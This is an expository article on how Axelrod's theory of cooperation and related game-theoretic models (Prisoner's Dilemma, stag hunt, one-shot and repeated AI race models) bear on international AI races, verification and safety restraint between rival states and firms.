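# Axelrod's theory of cooperation in debates over AI races and international AI governance

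## When does Axelrod's theory say that rivals will cooperate?

Robert Axelrod is an American political scientist whose best-known book, *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), asks when self-interested parties will cooperate without an authority to make them. He began the work with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, two nuclear powers with no common government. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied his reasoning to the companies and states competing to build the most powerful AI systems. Many of these writers think that such systems could do great harm and that haste raises the danger. No world government exists to order every developer to slow down, so the question is whether rivals can hold back out of self-interest.

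Axelrod's theory gives conditions under which they can. The conditions come from a game with two players and two moves.

### A single round

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two scientists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, invented it around 1950. In the original story two prisoners must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between informing on the other (defecting) and staying silent (cooperating). Axelrod used these payoffs, in points for the player on the left:

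| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing. Defecting earns more in both cases, so two sensible players end with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In his memoir *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod (2023) gives the arms race as an example. Each side races ahead for fear of falling behind, though both would have been better off slowing down.

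Repeating the game a known number of times does not give players a reason to cooperate. Nobody can retaliate after the last move, so both players defect on it. Because both foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate on the move before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier move, back to the first. Axelrod came across this proof as a student, in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. He thought the logic was impeccable but doubted that anyone facing a real opponent for 200 moves would play that way.

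### The two tournaments

To find out how good players would behave, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players repeat the game and can base each move on earlier ones. He reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). The fourteen entries came from political science, economics, psychology, sociology and mathematics. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Each game lasted 200 moves, and Axelrod ran the tournament five times to reduce the effect of chance, according to Tesfatsion's *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (2003). Two programs that always cooperated would have scored 600 points each in a game, and two that always defected would have scored 200 each.

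The simplest entry, tit for tat, won with an average score of about 504. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport, a peace researcher at the University of Toronto, had submitted it.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes a second, larger tournament, which Axelrod held after publishing his analysis of the first and which tit for tat also won. The 62 entrants, who included a ten-year-old computer hobbyist and several professors, all knew that tit for tat was the strategy to beat. Axelrod also removed the known last move by giving the game a fixed chance, about one in 290, of ending after each move.

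Tit for tat won without ever outscoring an opponent. A player can outscore the other only by defecting more often, which tit for tat never does. It scored well by getting long runs of cooperation from many different programs, while more aggressive entries lowered one another's scores. In a later summary of the book, Axelrod traced its success to four properties. It is "nice", his word for a strategy that is never the first to defect. It answers a defection at once, returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, and is easy for the other player to understand. Being nice mattered a great deal, as the eight nice entries in the first tournament took the top eight places. The value of answering at once surprised Axelrod. He had expected patience to help, but a slow response let the other program learn that defection was profitable.

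Axelrod's two computer tournaments are better evidence that reciprocity can succeed than that any one program is the right policy for a government or a company. To check whether tit for tat had won only because other entries were weak, Axelrod simulated a population in which low scorers gradually died out, and tit for tat still came first. He and the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest also let strategies evolve from a random start, and most of the successful ones came to resemble tit for tat. But no strategy is best against every set of opponents. Axelrod found that a more patient program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament had anyone entered it, but it finished 24th when someone entered it in the second. Tit for tat's success also depended on the scoring, since it would have had no wins if the tournaments had counted head-to-head victories.

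### How much the future must count

The more general result is algebraic. It uses w, Axelrod's symbol for the shadow of the future, which is the weight that expected later rounds carry in a present choice. The value of w lies between 0 and 1. A point in the next round is worth w points now, a point in the round after that is worth w², and so on. w depends on how likely the players are to meet again and how much they value later gains compared with present ones. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another round, and players value a point then at 80 per cent of a point now, w is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

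The easiest case is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates with it earns R in every round, which adds up to R/(1 − w). A player who defects earns T once and P ever after, which adds up to T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which rearranges to w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

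With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. A player who cheats gains 2 points in the current round and loses 2 points in every later round. At w = 1/2, the later rounds together carry the same weight as the current one, so the gain and the losses cancel.

A rival can also exploit tit for tat's forgiveness by alternating between defection and cooperation, collecting T, S, T, S and so on. Each pair of rounds earns T + wS, against R + wR for steady cooperation. Alternating therefore does no better than cooperating when w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. Axelrod (1981), in *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, considered a whole population whose members meet in pairs. Tit for tat resists invasion, meaning that no lone newcomer with another strategy can do better than the natives, exactly when w is at least the larger of the two fractions, which is 2/3 with these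 payoffs. If players do not discount later gains, so that w is only the chance of another round, a w of 2/3 means an expected total of three rounds.

A threshold of 0.67 is not demanding, but it depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff T rises from 5 to 5.9 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold rises to about 0.97. The more a player can gain by cheating, the closer the players must come to valuing the future as highly as the present.

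A high w does not guarantee cooperation either. In a population that always defects, a single cooperator only loses points, however long the future. Cooperation can start there if a few reciprocators deal with one another often enough. At w = 0.9, tit for tat players do better than the defectors around them once about 5 per cent of their meetings are with each other. Under game theory's folk theorem, mutual cooperation is also only one of many outcomes that players can sustain when the shadow of the future is long enough. They can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure by defecting.

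### Misread moves

Governments and companies often can't tell what a rival has done, whereas the programs in Axelrod's tournaments always had an accurate record of each other's moves. Axelrod considers this the most important criticism of his work. Suppose two players both follow tit for tat and one mistakes a cooperative move for a defection. That player retaliates, the other sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns defecting until another error happens to stop them.

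The remedy is to respond a little less than the provocation would justify. Axelrod and Jianzhong Wu reran the second tournament's 63 programs with occasional errors and added some new strategies. One was a generous tit for tat, which leaves 10 per cent of defections unpunished. Another was a contrite tit for tat, which does not retaliate when its own mistaken defection has provoked the other side. Both did well, and the contrite version came to dominate over many simulated generations.

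Generosity makes defection more rewarding, because some defections go unpunished. If a player forgives one defection in ten, the two thresholds worked out above rise from 0.50 to about 0.56 and from 0.67 to about 0.74. Players can also exploit generosity deliberately. At a U.S.–Soviet conference in 1988, Axelrod had two security specialists play before an audience and told them that each move had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong. The American, Catherine Kelleher, cooperated on only three of nine moves. The Soviet player, Sergei Blagovolin, cooperated on five and attributed most of her defections to error. Kelleher said afterwards that she had expected him to.

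### From the game to relations between states

Axelrod's most famous real-world example comes from the trenches of the First World War. Small British and German units that faced each other for months often held their fire, against orders, as long as the other side did the same. Neither side shelled the other's ration wagons, because its own would have been shelled in return. This restraint did not require trust, only that the same soldiers would still be facing each other the next day. The example is weak evidence for the theory, and Axelrod concedes that he chose it from a huge number of possible historical events and meant it as an illustration. He also cites a broader study by the political scientist Paul Huth of 58 attempts at deterrence between 1885 and 1983. When defenders matched the attacker's military moves, the probability of success was 33 per cent higher than when they fell short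 or escalated further. However, that finding concerns crises, not restraint in building weapons.

Axelrod recommends promoting cooperation by enlarging the shadow of the future. This can be done by making the relationship more durable, so that neither side expects it to end, or by making interactions more frequent. One way to make interactions more frequent is to break a large bargain into small ones. If two states agree to disarm in a single step, each has a strong temptation to cheat. If they disarm in many stages, a state that cheats gains only one stage's advantage before the other can stop disarming.

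These conditions assume that each side notices when the other defects. Axelrod holds that arms control agreements are stable only if the parties can detect violations before these accumulate too far. Under grim trigger, cooperation is harder to sustain when the detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment others can see it, is longer. If the lag lasts k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of them, and the condition for cooperation becomes wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With Axelrod's payoffs, w must be at least 0.5 for a lag of one round, 0.84 for four rounds and 0.93 for ten.

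Axelrod's theory entered the study of international relations most directly through *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, an article he wrote with Robert Keohane, a scholar of international institutions. "Anarchy" here means the absence of a common government. Axelrod and Keohane (1985) explain much of the cooperation and discord among states by three factors: how far their interests coincide, how much future payoffs matter to them now (the "shadow of the future"), and how many players there are. Perceptions affect the first factor because leaders act on the payoffs they believe they face. The number of players matters because reciprocity requires them to identify whoever defected, punish only that party, and have reason to take on the burden of punishing. All three are harder in a large group, where each player can leave the punishing to others.

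Axelrod and Keohane also distinguished trade from security in a way that matters a good deal for AI. A country that breaks a trade bargain can almost always expect retaliation, because its partner will still be there next year, but in military affairs a successful first strike may destroy the victim's ability to retaliate.

In 1995 Axelrod explained his ideas at a United Nations meeting in Vienna to people from the warring parties of the former Yugoslavia. One of them objected that he was assuming players who "have equal power and can't be annihilated", and asked what followed if that was false. Axelrod had no good answer. He spent part of the next year on models in which one side can wipe out the other, but could not improve on those that economists had already built for price wars. He later distinguished rivals who expect to go on living with each other, which are the kind his theory is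 about, from rivals where at least one side means to destroy the other.

### Four conditions to test on AI

Axelrod has written about AI governance, but his published work does not include an argument about AI races. Other writers have applied his theory to them. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, an April 2024 paper he wrote with LaForge, Slaughter and 15 others, recommends hotlines and other channels between rival states, but does not use the Prisoner's Dilemma or discuss a race to build AI. His *Curriculum Vitae* of November 2025 lists a new edition of *The Evolution of Cooperation* with a new afterword, but no book or article devoted to AI races.

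Those arguments stand or fall on four conditions:

1. Both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, where racing means developing AI at full speed. In the table above, R is greater than P. A developer who thinks the danger slight may not see the payoffs that way.
2. The parties expect to meet again, and care enough about those later meetings for w to clear the threshold.
3. Each side sees the other's breaches in time. For an AI agreement this is the task of verification, the methods by which parties check that the others are keeping it.
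4. The injured party can still respond. If the race is winner-take-all, so that its winner gains an advantage rivals can never reverse, the loser may see the breach clearly and have no move left that hurts.

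## What if the race to build powerful AI is run only once?

Axelrod's players restrain each other because each can respond to the other's last move. In a race that ends when someone wins, the loser may not get that chance. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models an AI race as a one-shot game, which is played only once, so no later move can reward or punish. The paper was first a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

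### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

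A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much ground as the difference in skill between the best possible team and the worst.

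Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the gain from cutting is εse/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two balance when

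se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, s and the risk are both 1/2.

Both teams would prefer full safety on both sides, since each could then expect a payoff of 1/2 instead of the 1/4 it gets in equilibrium. But full safety does not last, because a team facing a fully careful rival does best to lower its own safety level, s, to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54.

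### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

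A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), or full safety if that is 1 or more. Weaker teams therefore take more risks. A team's carelessness does harm only if it wins, and a weak team knows that it probably won't, so cutting safety adds little expected harm and still improves its odds. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to allow for the possibility that it would have won without cutting safety.

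When every team's capability is public, only the gap ∆ between the two most capable teams matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team can overtake only by setting its own below s − ∆. Overtaking is then worth just under s − ∆ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader lowers s to ∆/e, so the leader can take full precautions without being overtaken only if it is at least e ahead. If the top two teams know they are equally capable, neither takes any precautions.

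In this model, having no information is never more dangerous than having some. Which kind of information is more dangerous depends on enmity, as the last row of the table shows. Adding teams also usually increases the risk. With e = 1, µ = 1 and no information, going from two teams to five raises it from 50 to 80 per cent.

The teams in this model learn how strong their rivals are but not how they act, and they have no later move in which to respond. The model therefore has no place for reciprocity, and its results only seem to contradict Axelrod's view that cooperation depends on seeing what the other side does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could leave the equilibrium by merging, building trust and making agreements, but they do not model what would make a team keep such an agreement.

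### No move left to punish with

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the real race is like this. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. He thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive even against a nuclear power. He calls a safety treaty between the United States and China "fanciful" because "breakout" would be too easy, meaning that either side could start a secret crash programme and get too far ahead for the other to catch up.

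Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads. A superpower that cheated by building a few hundred more would have gained little, since the other side could still have destroyed it. An agreement to have no superintelligence is closer to an agreement to have no warheads, under which the first to cheat gains an enormous advantage.

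Hunter Ash, a commentator who takes little interest in AI safety, made a related argument on social media in 2026. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, quotes it at length in order to answer it. Ash says nuclear deterrence works because a state can build the weapons without using them. If critics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most work, are right about it, then "Making it and “firing” it are the same action," and a state that held back could not retaliate. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* (2026), a commentary from an Australian think tank, also holds that deterrence fails in a strict winner-take-all race. It calls for restructuring the game, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win by a healthy margin and then offer China terms.

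How likely must a knockout be before Axelrod's reasoning fails? A small change to the grim trigger condition gives an idea. The calculation is only an illustration and comes from neither Axelrod nor his critics. Suppose that a player who defects has a probability q of winning for good, after which it earns T in every round. With probability 1 − q the defection fails to settle the matter and the usual punishment follows, with P in every later round. Cooperation is then at least as good as defection when

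R/(1 − w) ≥ T + w[qT + (1 − q)P]/(1 − w), which rearranges to w ≥ (T − R)/((T − P)(1 − q)).

With Axelrod's payoffs, the threshold for w is 0.50 if q is zero, 0.56 if q is 10 per cent, 0.67 at 25 per cent and 0.83 at 40 per cent. Once q reaches one half, no w below 1 is enough. Lengthening the shadow of the future, Axelrod's main remedy, does not help beyond that point, because a patient player gives more weight to the permanent prize as well as to the punishment. T is also a modest prize for winning a race to build powerful AI. If the winner earned 10 points in each later round instead of 5, no w below 1 would sustain cooperation once q reached about 22 per cent.

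The objection is therefore sound if q is large, but nobody has measured q for AI. Its size depends on how suddenly the advantage would come. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a very rapid jump in capability. If progress were gradual, other states could see the result coming and respond in time by building their own systems, stealing the leader's or attacking its data centres.

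The political scientist Robert Powell studied the underlying problem in his 1991 paper *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. The states in his model care only about their own gains, but each can use an advantage over the other to attack it. When war would do the attacker little harm, a state that has been cheated may be too weak to punish the other, and cooperation breaks down. When war would be so damaging that neither state would start one, cooperation becomes possible again. The calculation with q is cruder because it leaves to chance whether a lead becomes a permanent victory. In Powell's model, that depends on how much harm a state would suffer by using its lead. For AI, this harm might be small if Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear forces.

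### Restraint without repetition

Another reply is that the game has only one round but is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the LessWrong essay's model, winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W, losing to a rival's controlled AI is worth −W, and a disaster is worth −D to both sides. If neither side builds, both get 0. If one side builds, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has probability p. If both build, the probability of disaster is still p, and otherwise each side is equally likely to win.

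A side that builds while the other holds back can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is worse than the 0 it would get by also holding back when

p > W/(W + D).

Above that threshold the game is a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other does. The name comes from a parable of Rousseau's about hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both players prefer the first. These are one side's expected payoffs when W = 1 and D = 9:

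| | Disaster risk 5% | Disaster risk 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Build while the other holds back (T) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both hold back (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both build (P) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Hold back while the other builds (S) | −1.40 | −2.60 |

The left-hand column is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the right-hand column is a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the game changes from the first to the second at a 10 per cent risk of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1 per cent risk if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's claim that restraint needs a risk well above 50 per cent holds only for someone who thinks disaster is no worse than winning is good. How bad it is to lose does not affect the threshold, because a side cannot lose to a rival that has not built anything.

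The older model has the same trade-off. On the payoff scale that Armstrong and colleagues use, D = 9W corresponds to an enmity of only 0.2. At that level, two teams that know neither their own capabilities nor each other's take full precautions whenever µ is at least 0.4. The worst results in their paper come from teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the premise of those who say the United States must race, which is that superintelligence would overpower every army. If so, a rival with nuclear weapons would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The system would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control, and the rapid progress that made it so strong would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if control held, the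 few people in charge could overturn a democracy at home. A state that understood these dangers would not want to build superintelligence unless it expected another state to.

The first two dangers matter to any government that wants to survive. The third is a less reliable deterrent, because the people who expect to be in charge may not see it as a drawback.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the reply a fuller one-shot model with a frontrunner and a laggard. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of disaster, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk if it wins. They take that figure loosely from surveys of AI researchers. A pause here is a switch to maximum safety, so one side still wins eventually even if both pause. The cost of disaster, C, is measured against a safe win worth 1. Four situations can arise:

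- **Preemption:** both states race, because C is too low to outweigh the fear of being second.
- **Trust:** this is the stag hunt, with both mutual pausing and mutual racing stable.
- **Safe Harmony:** both pause whatever the other does.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Under their formulas, when two equally capable states are in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, mutual pausing becomes stable once C is about 1.6, and mutual racing stays stable until C reaches about 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning. The thresholds are lower than the essay's partly because racing against a paused equal does not guarantee victory. With the lower uncertainty, it raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

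Roussel and colleagues also argue that states are raising their estimates of C. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, opinion polls, and a declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. This evidence shows that more people worry about AI, but not that any government now considers a disaster several times as bad as winning is good.

### Why RAND's researchers find a Prisoner's Dilemma

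In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Exactly one of them is certain to develop AGI, so neither can stop the technology by holding back. The first to develop it gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to account for the added danger.

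When a country accelerates against a rival that keeps to the baseline, its better odds are worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and a stag hunt, which is a kind of coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4, the gain is 2 points, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when c is below 2.

RAND's researchers say that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma if both countries think the prize outweighs the danger, which the essay's threshold also implies. The dispute over which game describes the race is mostly about the size of the danger, and partly about the alternative to racing. A country that compares racing with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence has more to gain from restraint than one that expects AGI to arrive anyway. Abraham and colleagues add a version with repeated investment, in which grim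 trigger can sustain the baseline pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady progress brings enough benefit in the meantime.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, call competition between the United States and China a stag hunt for another reason. They think both countries would gain more from trade, shared standards and avoiding mistakes than from working alone, and that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it. This may well describe ordinary commercial AI, but it does not address Aschenbrenner's argument, which is about a system whose owner could disarm everyone else.

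### Who has to believe in the danger?

Mutual restraint in a stag hunt requires both sides to think the risk is high enough. If D is 9W and one government puts the risk at 5 per cent, that government does best to build regardless of what the other does. The other government then does best to build too, however frightened it is. The ratio of D to W is also a matter of opinion. A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that a leader might expect superintelligence to bring a vastly longer life, which would make winning worth far more. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the threshold would be 50 per cent, as Ash supposed.

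The essay's author replies that the people in charge already take the danger seriously, citing Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have both put its probability at 10 per cent or more. At D = 9W, 10 per cent is exactly the borderline. The fact that such people keep racing doesn't show which game they are playing, because mutual racing is an equilibrium of both. A developer may race because it wants to win whatever others do, or only because it expects them to race.

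Even when two sides both fear disaster, each needs assurance that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is 90 per cent confident that it could control a superintelligence, but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control of its own. The United States therefore builds, because it sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster if it builds and a 20 per cent chance if it holds back.

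They argue that verification need not be perfect, because the required confidence falls as mutual racing gets worse compared with mutual restraint. Under the essay's payoffs, with D = 9W and a 20 per cent risk of disaster, a side should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that the other will. At a risk of 15 per cent it must be 63 per cent sure, and at 10 per cent it must be certain. The badness of losing did not affect the threshold for a stag hunt, but it does affect the required confidence. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence required at a 20 per cent risk rises from 44 to 71 per cent.

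The risk of disaster may also change. If researchers used a pause to reduce it from 20 per cent to 5, the stag hunt in the table above would turn back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Roussel and colleagues expect something similar in a race with many moves, where pausing would make sense only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. From then on, fear of the technology would no longer keep the two sides from racing, and an agreement between them would need some way to penalise breaking it.

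## Can rival AI developers restrain each other over repeated moves?

A rival can penalise a broken agreement only if it has another move to make. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to model AI races with many moves. In its model, developers compete over repeated rounds for a large final prize and earn a smaller benefit in each round. Developers who work safely bear an extra cost and advance at speed 1, while those who work unsafely advance at a faster speed, s. A developer who always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains, and one who does so half the time has half that probability.

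The simulated developers always work safely, always work unsafely, or play tit for tat with safe work as the cooperative move, and they tend to copy whichever strategy has the highest payoff. In a short race, where the final prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, developers as a group do better with safe work when p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe strategies spread only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is 50 per cent faster, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Regulation helps between the two thresholds, because all developers would gain from safety there but unsafe ones take over without it. Above 0.78, developers work safely anyway. Below 0.33, regulation would lower their average payoff, though this measure ignores harm to anyone outside the race.

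Tit for tat makes no difference to those thresholds. A developer that starts safely and then copies its rival falls behind on the first move, and copying does not let it catch up. In a very long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize, and the safe and reciprocal strategies can take over. Reciprocity in such races helps most when a regulator is unlikely to catch unsafe work.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

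*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models a race with no finish line in which a disaster would hit both sides. At every moment, two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety level, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Once it is above, disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster arrives, can rise as capability gets further ahead of safety.

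A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Firms care only about profit, and they discount later profits at rate r. Under pacing, both firms advance at speed g, in step with safety.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race, the hazard may keep changing as they leave safety behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it by the effective hazard, h, which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly as much. Per unit of current profit, the two courses are worth:

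- racing together: 1/(r − (α − β) + h)
- pacing together: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Mutual pacing is worth at least as much to the firms as mutual racing when h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), the lower cutoff. Below it, the firms prefer mutual racing, so the first of Axelrod's conditions fails and no threat can sustain restraint. Everyone else might still prefer them to pace, because the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster.

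The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the point at which a firm in the lead would gain by holding back for a while even if its rival never slows down. By slowing from full speed to g, the firm gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth but avoids the hazard. If the rival slows too, the firm also avoids (1 − g)β of harm from the rival's progress, so the lower cutoff is (1 − g)β below the upper one.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. When h is below 0.5, universal racing is an equilibrium but lasting mutual pacing is not. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, only pacing is an equilibrium of the two, though this does not rule out every other dangerous pattern. Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe real companies. Over one unit of time, two racing firms' profits grow to about 2.7 times their starting level, and a constant hazard of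 0.9 gives a 59 per cent chance of disaster.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with h = 0.9 and r = 3, in which one firm is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the firm races immediately, it can expect 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If it slows down until its rival draws level, and then has to race because the rival never slows, it can expect 0.3396. It therefore races, although the difference is only 1.5 per cent. By the same formulas, slowing down would be worth about 0.370 if the rival were going to pace after catching up. The two cases have the same danger and profits and differ only in what the firm expects its rival to do, as in a stag hunt.

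Faster safety progress favours pacing because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, because patient firms care more about the later, more dangerous stages of the race. In Axelrod's theory, patience helps cooperation because players care more about later punishment. Pacing must also start early enough, because capability already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, and the leader prefers to keep racing if safety is too far behind.

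### When does the threat of racing work?

Fudenberg and Koh also let firms respond to each other's past conduct. Under grim trigger, each firm threatens to race for ever if the other races. This threat is credible if the hazard never rises above (1 − g)α, because racing is then the best reply to a racer. Grim trigger then sustains permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer permanent pacing to mutual racing. There is no separate threshold for the shadow of the future, because the rival responds at once and the cheat never gets a lead. This is the earlier condition wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) with a detection lag, k, of zero.

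When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing requires no threat, because each firm can hold back out of self-interest regardless of what it has seen the other do.

Real AI companies cannot see each other's progress at once, because they have models in internal use before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by a fixed lag, L, before a firm's new capability is deployed and its rival can see it. A cheat can race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even after the rival starts racing too. At intermediate hazards, mutual pacing is therefore an equilibrium only if L is no longer than a limit, L*. Putting a constant hazard into their formula, with the same values of α, β, g and r, gives these limits:

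| Hazard when capability is ahead of safety | Longest lag that allows pacing (L*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

If one unit of time is a year, the limit on the lag is about a month at a hazard of 0.6 and seven months at 0.9. A greater hazard allows a longer lag because a firm that cheats is less likely to survive to benefit from its lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by committing to reveal internal progress, for example to outside evaluators who work inside the company.

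When developers move repeatedly, transparency helps because a firm can respond to what it sees, which makes cheating less profitable for its rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, however, information can raise the risk of an AI disaster.

Two of the model's assumptions make restraint easier than it may be in practice. First, a lead brings higher profits but never lets a firm shut its rival out, so the model does not address the winner-take-all objection. Second, firms observe each other's moves after a delay but without error. Under grim trigger, one false alarm would start a permanent race, which would expose the punishing firm to disaster as well as its rival.

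### What if a firm that stops cannot restart?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that develop a technology at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from development, so it ends once both firms have stopped, and both keep earning from what they have built. Since neither can punish the other by starting again, a firm can restrain its rival only by stopping first and expecting the rival to follow.

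Rival firms can restrain each other well if each immediately sees when the other stops. At some point the technology becomes so risky that a firm would rather stop than advance, even if its rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so in every equilibrium both have stopped by that point.

The argument is weaker when a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped, because the rival falls behind and the danger continues in the meantime. In one of the paper's examples, stopping together is worth 10 per unit of current profit, racing for ever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone without ever being noticed is worth 0.74. Racing for ever is an equilibrium if firms take more than 15 units of time on average to notice a stop. If they notice sooner, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Even slow detection is enough in this example because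 stopping together is worth so much more than racing. Each firm would still prefer to stop second, so both may go somewhat past the safe point while each waits for the other.

The paper then considers firms that are unsure whether their rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. If trust is low, meaning each firm thinks its rival is probably crazy, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria. At high trust, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and two sensible firms are unlikely to race for ever.

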